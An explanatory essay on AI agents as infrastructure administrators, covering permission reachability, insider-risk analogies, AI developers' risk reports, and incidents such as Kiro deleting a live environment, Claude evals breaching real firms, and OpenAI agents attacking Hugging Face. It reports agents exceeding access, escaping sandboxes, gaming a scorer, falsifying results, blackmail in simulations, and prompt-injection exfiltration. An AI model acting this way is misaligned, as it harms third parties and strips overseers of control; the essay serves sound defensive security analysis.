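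Human supervision of this access is limited. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of the agent's requests for permission. In February, most of Anthropic's own users let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking, and only some of its autonomous agents ran in sandboxes (restricted environments). For more than 90% of employees, a second model checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. After further automated filtering, a researcher read summaries of the remaining cases and about 20 full transcripts.

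rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the next edition, gives later figures. The monitor that saw both the request and the model's response covered 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that monitoring now covered most other internal use of agents. These figures concern supervision more than permissions, and they don't show how many agents hold administrator accounts.

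### The assumption, part by part

Common Criteria's profiles assume that administrators are competent, aren't hostile, and follow the organisation's guidance. Many designs also rely on two conditions that may be unwritten: someone can hold an administrator responsible, and each account belongs to one person.

Vetting and supervision provide some evidence that a person isn't hostile, but for a model the evidence comes mostly from tests. In February, Anthropic did not believe that Opus 4.6 had dangerous, coherent goals. It thought its investigations would probably have found such goals if they were active in many contexts, but it did not expect to find misbehaviour that appears only in contexts it hadn't studied. Overnight maintenance of a live cluster could easily be such a context.

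Competence is easier to measure. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable but not fully reliable at many tasks that take a human specialist hours. Its staff reported that the model struggled with week-long tasks with ordinary ambiguity and with understanding the organisation's priorities when it had to make a trade-off. Newer models are more capable, but the weakness matters because administrators make such trade-offs all the time. An AI administrator that doesn't know whether the company would prefer an outage or a gap in its logs will sometimes choose wrongly, even if it writes good code.

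AI agents may follow instructions from sources that have no authority. An employee knows that the staff handbook has authority and a stranger's web page doesn't, but a language model receives both as text. A well-written instruction in a web page or support ticket can therefore redirect it.

Ways of holding human administrators accountable work poorly for AI systems. Martin and Mercer consider it unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system accountable in a meaningful sense, and they find no agreement on who should answer for it instead. In their comparison of humans and AI, the closest equivalent to a disciplinary measure is decommissioning. A company can make a named employee responsible for each agent, which gives the employee a reason to be careful but imposes no consequence on the agent.

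The last condition, one account per person, can fail in two ways. If an agent uses an employee's account, the log can't distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. If the agent has its own account, many copies of it may use that account at once, along with any sub-agents they start. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suspects the answer is a mixture. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, receives a restricted token for each session, which can expire or be invalidated without affecting the user's credentials.

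### Four reasons for the same action

Suppose the overnight agent cuts how long the company keeps its audit logs from 90 days to one. The change takes effect because the agent's account has permission to make it. The agent's principals, the people and organisations it acts for, did not want this. It could have happened for at least four reasons.

The agent may have followed injected instructions, which somebody placed in a file or message for it to read. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. The model's defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the legitimate user. According to Anthropic, a human contractor given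 that script would have done the same.

The agent may have misunderstood its instructions. If an engineer asked it to clear old logs to free disk space, it could have thought this included the audit log.

Another possibility is that the AI was over-zealous in pursuing its task. A full disk was blocking an update, and shortening the retention period was the quickest way to finish the job. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ones nobody thought to forbid. When its models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic judged their actions misaligned. But it found that they never pursued anything beyond their assigned exercises, and that in some cases they tried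 to stop the task.

Finally, the agent may have had a goal of its own and removed the log to conceal something. The evidence comes mainly from experiments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated high-stakes situations in which leading models covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In earlier simulations, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Simulations don't establish how often this would happen in ordinary work, and it is debatable whether the models had goals in any strong sense. Martin and Mercer attribute much apparent deceit to ambiguous prompts and patterns in the training data, though the log is lost whichever explanation is right.

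Each reason an agent might take a bad action calls for a different improvement. Filters help against injected instructions, clearer requests against misunderstanding, and better training against the other two. All of these make a bad action less likely, but the company may not know which of them it needs, even after one has happened. rud.is reports that an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster, and that Anthropic believes this was a mistake but can't confirm it because there is no monitoring record.

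### A guarantee that does not depend on intent

A designer can set the question of intent aside by looking at what the agent's credentials permit. Let Permitted be the set of all sequences of actions that the credentials allow, including actions that obtain further credentials. Let Chosen be the sequences the agent would actually carry out, for any of the four reasons or none. If the system enforces its permissions, everything in Chosen is also in Permitted. For a security property P, it follows that:

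if P holds after every sequence in Permitted, then P holds after every sequence in Chosen

The designer can protect an agent's credentials without knowing whether any misuse would be deliberate. If the credentials are safe with the worst possible user, they are also safe with a confused or manipulated one. Anthropic gives the example of keeping credentials out of the sandbox so that they can't be stolen from it, whether the cause would have been the user, the model or an attacker.

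Some properties can't meet this standard. An agent that may restart any server may restart all of them repeatedly, so the company can't guarantee availability against it. Permissions also can't ensure good work, because a permitted configuration change may still be foolish. For these properties, the company has to rely on evidence about how the agent behaves. It also has to trust the software that enforces the permissions, since an agent that exploits a flaw in that software can act outside Permitted. This concern grows as models get better at hacking.

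One reasonable objection to planning for every permitted action is that most of them are unlikely. Anthropic considers both how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. In its view, safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but growing access has made them potentially more damaging, and not using agents now means giving up more. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with 18 practitioners to propose a related hypothesis for others to test. They suggest that an agent's authority should fit the safeguards around it, and that a poor fit produces either excessive risk or needless friction.

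The objection is persuasive for damage that a company can repair. If the agent sets the wrong memory limit on a server, an engineer can correct it, and guarding against every such mistake would take more work than it saved. But nobody can retrieve model weights once they are published, so a low estimated likelihood of publication is much less reassuring, especially when the estimate comes from tests that may have missed the relevant context. A company can therefore apply the strict standard to a few properties and accept evidence about behaviour for the rest.

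### Following what the agent can change

One permission may lead to another, so a list of the agent's direct permissions isn't enough to work out what is in Permitted. To find the indirect ones, the designer draws a graph with a point for every account, program, file and setting, and an arrow from X to Y if whoever controls X can change Y without anyone else's consent. Starting from the agent, the designer marks every point that an arrow leads to, then follows the arrows from each newly marked point until there are no new points to mark. This process always ends because there are finitely many points.

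Call the marked points, including the agent itself, R. Let D(P) be the set of components and parties that property P depends on. The test is then:

the agent is in the trusted computing base for P if R and D(P) have at least one member in common

For confidentiality, D(P) must include everyone who can read the data, because they can leak it without changing anything. An agent with permission to read the model weights is therefore in the trusted computing base for the weights' confidentiality even before the designer follows any arrows.

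Suppose the example company keeps its settings as text files in a configuration repository, and a deployment program with full administrative rights automatically applies them. The agent is allowed to edit the repository so that it can adjust memory limits and install updates. The repository also defines how long the company keeps its logs and which permissions each role has, including roles at the key management service.

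| Round | Newly within the agent's reach | How the agent gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Configuration repository | It has permission to edit the files |
| 2 | Role permissions, log retention, model server software | The deployment program applies the edited files |
| 3 | The agent's own limits, the audit log, the key service's policy | It gives itself a stronger role; a shorter retention period deletes old entries |
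| 4 | Permission to decrypt the stored weights | It rewrites the key policy, as a key administrator could |

A fifth round adds nothing that matters here. The company's access list would still describe the account as one that can edit configuration files.

On ordinary hardware, the agent is in the trusted computing base for the confidentiality of prompts, because it can replace the model server with a version that copies them. It is also in the trusted computing base for the completeness of the audit log, so a company that plans to catch the agent's misbehaviour by reading the log is relying on the agent not to alter it. The agent can also remove any limits the company has placed on its role.

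An agent can be in the trusted computing base for one property but not for a similar one. Suppose the cluster also sends a copy of each log entry to a server that the security team configures separately, but the setting that sends the copies is in the agent's repository. The agent can stop new entries from arriving, so it is in the trusted computing base for the record of future events. It can't erase entries already on that server, so the record of past events doesn't depend on it. Moving the files that define roles and logs out of the agent's repository would change whether the agent is in the trusted computing base for several of these properties.

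The test can overstate the agent's power because it treats every arrow as complete control. If the deployment program accepts memory limits only within a narrow range, the arrow from the repository to those limits is fairly harmless. The designer can use a positive result to decide where to look more closely. A negative result is more useful, but it is reliable only if the graph has no missing arrows.

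Arrows on the graph are easy to miss, as happened with Claude Cowork. Cowork could reach only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which it needs to work. An outside report to Anthropic described how a malicious file in the user's folder could supply instructions and an attacker's API key, and Claude would then upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter would allow the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants the agent every function available at that address. On the graph, the API needed arrows to every customer account that could receive files, but the filter's designers had effectively drawn only one, to Anthropic.

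Human approval is another difficult case. Under the definition, there is no arrow if a person must agree to each change. But Anthropic found that its users' review of commands was weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Users approved 93% of requests, which doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. Still, a cautious designer would draw the arrow without evidence that reviewers reject harmful requests.

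Anyone who can put text in front of the agent may be able to change what it does, and so gain access to everything it can reach. After the phishing exercise, staff at Anthropic posted the prompt that had worked in the company's internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. Staff then added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up. By the reachability test, every author whose text can redirect the agent belongs in the same trusted computing bases as the agent.

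The agent may also be able to change its own later behaviour, through notes it saves for its next session or through the data used to train its successor. Anthropic lists poisoning that data among the ways a model could contribute to a later catastrophe. A designer who considers only the production cluster would miss the second route if the agent's account can also reach the training system.

### Comparing agents with human insiders

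Security teams already have methods for dealing with people whose access makes them dangerous. In a January 2025 RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer proposed applying some of these methods to AI. Their longer paper compares AI with people on four signs of trustworthiness from earlier research: good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three carry over to AI reasonably well, but that intentions are harder to define because a model's outputs depend on its training data and instructions.

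The practical measures carry over to differing degrees. An organisation can evaluate a model before deployment and read its developer's documentation, in place of checking an applicant's criminal record and qualifications. Once the model has access, the organisation can use access controls, monitoring and investigation much as it would with staff. Martin and Mercer also warn about privilege creep, in which employees accumulate permissions over the years because nobody cancels the old ones. An agent could add to this by telling a systems manager that it can't finish its work without more access. On the graph, even one small addition could open a route to components that nobody intended the agent to reach.

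Some researchers expect AI insiders to be harder to catch than human ones. A model works faster and processes more information than a person, and it has probably read about every well-known insider case during training. But their evidence that AI insiders already exist is weak. It includes a robot that persuaded other robots to leave a showroom, and experiments that the researchers themselves think can be explained without any intent to deceive.

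Some limits of the comparison also favour the defender. An organisation can copy an agent and test the copies in thousands of staged situations before giving any of them an account. Martin and Mercer suggest that evaluating a language model might take a day, far less time than a sound assessment of a person. The tests are less informative if the model can recognise them, and Anthropic has seen a Claude model identify the benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. Copying also spreads any flaw to everywhere the agent works.

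Developers can inspect a model's internal workings and written reasoning, but they can't inspect an employee's thoughts. However, researchers only partly understand those workings, and Martin and Mercer caution that the written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. They point out that people's explanations of their own decisions have the same weakness.

An organisation can also replace a misbehaving agent with an earlier version within minutes, which it can't do with an employee who has developed a grievance. But rolling back the agent doesn't undo what it did, and restoring the damaged systems requires backups and records that the agent couldn't reach. In the configuration example, the company might restore last week's agent and still not know what this week's agent had changed.

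The comparison is weakest on deterrence. An employee who considers stealing weights has to think about prison, and Ding's conviction may discourage others. Martin and Mercer instead aim deterrence at outsiders who might try to manipulate an AI system. They also think a model is unlikely to turn hostile merely because someone is about to decommission it. The blackmail in the earlier simulations that Lynch and colleagues describe is evidence against this view, at least under experimental conditions. It also suggests that threatening an agent with shutdown could make matters worse.

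Anthropic relies instead on its ability to withdraw or modify a model. It argues that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to do so, which means a model would have to avoid detection consistently to achieve much. This doesn't require the model to fear anything, but it does require Anthropic to notice the attempts, and an agent that can shorten how long its own logs are kept could have the evidence deleted before anyone sees it. The insider comparison is therefore more useful for deciding what an account may do than for predicting what its holder will want.

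### How Anthropic's Risk Report treats its models

Anthropic's February Risk Report, the first published under version 3 of its policy, lists sabotage as one of four threat models. Sabotage here means that an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic allows for several causes, including persistent dangerous goals, goals that appear only in some situations, and "more innocent mistakes" where the stakes are high. A company that runs an agent overnight has to consider these causes and others.

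The appendix "Our AI models" groups models by where Anthropic offers them, how people use them, how capable they are and what is known about their alignment. For Opus 4.6, the alignment evidence was broadly but not universally reassuring. Anthropic had not evaluated the alignment of some customised models or of small models that perform narrow jobs such as detecting misuse. It considered many limited or little-used models low-risk whatever their alignment. It also did not monitor the use of Claude Gov, its version for national security customers.

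The inventory contains little about permissions beyond a statement that no other internal-only model had access comparable to that of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.6. Readers therefore can't tell from it which systems a model could change. A small model that detects misuse might deserve more attention than its modest abilities suggest if other safeguards depend on its output.

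Anthropic writes that it expects not to give Opus 4.6 higher security permissions than "a single insider" without further safeguards. This limit is high, because an engineer with persistent access to the systems that process model weights is a single insider, and the ASL-3 standard doesn't cover threats from such engineers. An agent with the same permissions would be within the limit but have access that the standard wasn't designed to protect against. Some controls would still apply to it, such as the rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. Anthropic also monitors its servers with systems built to catch outside attackers and malicious employees, and it says these "may" constrain misaligned models as well.

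Anthropic's case for low risk rests mainly on its beliefs about the model. It calls its safeguards against sabotage "relatively modest" and argues that they suffice because Opus 4.6 lacks dangerous goals and the ability to carry out complicated plans unnoticed. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe and rates how much each factor reduces the risk. It rates the model's lack of inclination as a strong factor for three routes and a moderate one for five. It rates monitoring and related safeguards as moderate for five routes and weak for three. One of the weak ratings is for the route closest to an agent administering its own infrastructure, in which a model keeps running inside Anthropic without authorisation.

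This is a defensible way to assess one model at one time, but the conclusion has to change when the model does. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. rud.is adds that Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating as a precaution.

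The August edition also defines the problem more narrowly. Its definition of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes, and its threat model concentrates on intentional harm, according to thezvi's long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. thezvi objects that an AI system pursuing some other end can do serious damage incidentally. The narrower definition is less useful for deciding what an administrator account should permit, because the company loses the audit log whether an agent deletes it by mistake or on purpose.

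A risk assessment can also omit part of the system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's later admission that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". That omission concerned protection against biological weapons, not sabotage, but a missing component would undermine a reachability test in the same way. rud.is reports that in August sophisticated insiders were still out of scope for weight security, and that there were simple ways to disable Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic describes them only in the unredacted edition, so outsiders can't tell whether one of its agents could use them.

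## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their access

From December 2025, companies and journalists reported cases in which AI agents damaged or broke into live systems without anyone intending it. In some, an operator had given the agent, or the engineer using it, more access than the job needed. In others, the operator wrongly believed that the agent couldn't reach the outside world. Some agents also disregarded clear instructions. Most of the detailed accounts come from the companies whose agents were involved.

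### Too much access: Amazon's Kiro and the deleted files

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, the Financial Times reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a system customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon blamed the disruption on a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions. It described the disruption as extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". Neither Amazon's statement nor the Reuters summary mentions any control that interrupted Kiro while it was running. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access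 to production, the live systems that customers depend on.

These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because Amazon describes what the role permitted and the Financial Times describes what the agent chose to do. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change. It argues that any tool or person with the same role could have caused the same problem. That is true and a good reason to fix the role, but an engineer asked to repair a live service would rarely choose to delete it. The accounts do disagree about a second outage, which the newspaper also attributed to AI tools, while Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false".

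In April 2026 a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). The agent, which ran on Claude, deleted a storage volume to try to get past an obstacle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A Russian news report, RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, adds that the backups were also lost and that the agent bypassed its safety instructions. Nine seconds is too short for a person to notice and intervene, so only a safeguard already in place could have worked.

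An AI agent's role in an October 2026 case is less certain. The production company Mastiff reportedly gave an agent access to the server holding a finished season of a Swedish reality show, and sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the agent deleted the season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, TV4's programme director also blamed a failed backup system but didn't entirely rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survived, so the company can re-edit the season, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

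Claude caused a law professor to lose a year of lecture notes, but he fared better because he could recover them from Dropbox. In both cases, the damage depended mainly on whether a usable copy survived.

### Isolation that did not exist: Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude had a machine to work from and wide freedom to choose its methods. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access.

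The test environments in fact had open internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environments, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection. The oversight was similar to the one in the hypothetical case of the support engineer, whom neither the provider nor the customer supervised.

In six test runs, the earliest in April 2026, Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then entered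 that company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into the third organisation's application.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real and carried on, in two of them reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but later convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the system calendar showed 2026. The research model stopped by itself once it found that the machine it had broken into was unrelated to the exercise.

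Apart from that model's own decision, the only intervention at the time came from the registry, whose security systems automatically removed the package. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't detected anything. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 old runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident. It began the review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.

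Anthropic said it would monitor evaluation records continuously and check its vendors more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, also lists a temporary halt to training and organisational changes.

Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out" of the test environment. If Anthropic's account is right, the phrase is misleading, because the models used a path that was already open.

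### Isolation that failed: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could install programs from an internal package service, which had its own internet connection. Until early July, many of the agents shared one login to this service. The setup was designed on the assumption that the service would only supply software.

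Agents had been using the service for other purposes since May. According to OpenAI's technical report, they left notes there for one another, which required only the login they already had. Every agent could write to the service, other agents could read from it, and the service itself could connect to the internet. Agents later exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet through it, despite the restriction on their own connections.

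*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the Redwood Research scientist who criticised Anthropic's exclusion of insiders. From 8 to 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

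By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters.

The agents' main aim was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' results.

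On 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which supported virtual machines used by agents. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages through the package service, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The service crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day.

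The attack on Hugging Face slowed on 12 July, when many agents' runs had ended and the stolen data had revealed little about the scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day, it linked the breach to its evaluations and stopped them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe what OpenAI has changed since the incident. It removed the package service from that research environment and now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. It requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes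 that the alert is false. OpenAI also locked away the weights of the model behind most of the attack, and it is training new models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

### An instruction disregarded: OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an account of another model's behaviour. This general-purpose model was built to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring, in a sandbox that blocked outside access. Earlier models that ran into such a block had stopped and returned to the user.

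In one task, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, OpenAI's workplace chat, but under the contest's rules, participants were to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spending about an hour finding a way around the sandbox so it could post to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission and little harm resulted, although other contestants had already seen it and six later record-setting entries cite it.

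In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's controls judged each action separately, so a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result the user would not have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, and trained this one to retain them better. It also built tests from the incidents and added a monitor that tracks the full sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks.

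In one of the missed actions, the model tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. The same command could have caused an outage on a server running a customer-facing service, so the low rating depended partly on where the model was working.

### Faulty configuration or faulty model

An operator can attribute each incident to the configuration, the model, or both. The configuration is at fault if it allowed damaging actions that the job didn't require, and the model is at fault if it chose to take them.

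| Case | Evidence of a faulty configuration | Evidence of a faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| AWS and Kiro | The role allowed too much | Kiro reportedly chose to delete a live environment |
| Database deleted in April | The agent could delete the data and its backups | It reportedly bypassed safety instructions |
| Anthropic's tests | The internet was open and the prompt said otherwise | Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target |
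| Hugging Face | Agents shared a login, and production safeguards were off | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway |
| Long-running model | The sandbox had a weakness, and two sets of instructions conflicted | The model spent an hour getting around a restriction |

The AWS case mainly supports the configuration explanation, since nobody disputes the excess permission and the only account of Kiro's decision comes from unnamed sources. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for how the models reached the internet and for most of what they did while they believed the exercise was simulated. This view is less convincing for the four Opus 4.7 runs, where correcting the model's false belief didn't stop the attack.

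The incident with the long-running model is the clearest evidence that the model itself was faulty. The user had said where to post, and the sandbox blocked posting elsewhere, so the model had two separate signs that a public post was unwanted.

The Hugging Face incident supports both readings about equally. OpenAI found that using its production instructions and software around the model could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Impossible tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

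Agents with the same access made different choices. Some read the message board, called the activity unethical and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of systems had increased during training that contributed to the main model, in some cases because the training rewarded them. Better permissions would have limited the damage without removing the tendency to cheat and probe systems.

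These incidents could have happened without the agents wanting to harm anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Of the four reasons an agent might depart from its principals' wishes, excess zeal best fits most of these cases.

Companies also have an interest in which explanation the public accepts. Amazon sells Kiro and Anthropic sells Claude, so a misconfigured permission is less embarrassing for them than a fault in how the product behaves. Their explanations may still be correct, but OpenAI's admission that its models were misaligned deserves more weight because it went against the company's commercial interest.

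### What the published cases leave out

Few of these cases match the overnight maintenance agent in the example company. Anthropic's incidents and the Hugging Face breach began in security tests where the models were told to attack something, and most of the harm was to outside systems. Kiro was changing live infrastructure, but there is no evidence that its own model ran there. The closest match is the OpenAI research cluster, but the agents took administrator access that no one had granted them. The cluster also supported the machines that carry out agents' commands, which is different from running the model itself.

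The number of known cases can't give a rate either. Roughly:

published cases = actual cases × share noticed × share disclosed

Published cases can't establish how many incidents occurred, because nobody knows what share of incidents operators notice and disclose. In a hypothetical example with 20 published cases, there were 200 incidents if operators noticed half of them and disclosed a fifth of those, but about 28 if they noticed 90% and disclosed 80% of those. Calculating an incident rate would also require knowing how much work agents did in total.

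Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of runs. Six out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic hasn't published how many of the 141,006 had an open path to the internet. The figure also comes from hacking exercises, so it can't predict how often a maintenance agent would misuse its account.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a broader count by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without an attacker. According to RIAMO, Cyera started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies, and found actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 involving deleted data. The agents almost always had access to a command line or code repository and didn't ask before running dangerous commands. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, and its collection includes only publicly reported incidents.

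Companies can also change how they describe an incident before outsiders see the account. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI disappeared before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

Outside investigators help, but the company may decide what they examine. OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to concentrate on 7 to 13 July and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the work lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security compromise as outside its scope. The attack on OpenAI's own cluster, the event most relevant to agents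 that administer infrastructure, was also outside the scope of the work.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some command results in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only in small, easily noticed tests. The two findings may concern different records. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address its causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

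## Why requiring two parties reduces risk

The peer review that Amazon introduced after the Kiro outage rests on "separation of privilege", the principle that a lock needing two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock needing one. This is one of eight design principles for protecting data listed in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which credits the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle applied to computers.

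Once the lock is shut, an organisation can keep the two keys in different places and make a different person, organisation or program responsible for each. Saltzer and Schroeder write that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information then. The rule therefore protects against an administrator who is careless, deceived or hostile. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

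Separation of privilege requires two or more independent parties or components to consent to a sensitive action. How much it helps depends mostly on how independent they are.

### Related principles

Least privilege, another of the eight principles, means giving every user and program only the permissions its job requires. A company that cuts the number of engineers who can read its model weights from 50 to 10 has applied least privilege, but each of the 10 can still copy the weights alone.

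Separation of duty comes from accounting. One clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it and a different clerk issues the cheque, so all three must take part to commit fraud. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the idea into computer security in 1987, in a paper comparing military and commercial security policies. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their paper prompted a workshop that October. Separation of duty divides a process into steps for different people, while separation of privilege can require two people to agree to a single step. Common Criteria's certificate-issuing profile uses both. It splits the work among several roles and requires two people to export a private key.

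Privilege separation, despite the similar name, is a way of writing software. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. OpenSSH kept unrestricted control of the machine throughout each connection, so a bug could give a stranger that control. The paper split the program into a small privileged "monitor" and a second process that handles network traffic with almost no permissions. The second process can, for example, request a signature from the monitor, but it never receives the signing key. The monitor accepts only requests that are valid at the current stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives any other.

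Splitting OpenSSH into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged process let about two-thirds of its code run without special privilege. Provos and colleagues found that the split would have limited the damage from several serious bugs already known in OpenSSH, with no significant loss of speed. But the monitor, though smaller than the original program, can still act without the other process's approval, so an attacker who takes it over controls the machine.

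### Multi-party authorization at Anthropic

Multi-party authorization applies separation of privilege to access requests. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed it for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced AI models. Under the proposal, nobody has persistent access to critical production systems. Employees must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic thought that even new AI companies without large resources could do this.

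Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a narrower system, which covers access to model weights. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, provides a justification and gets a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

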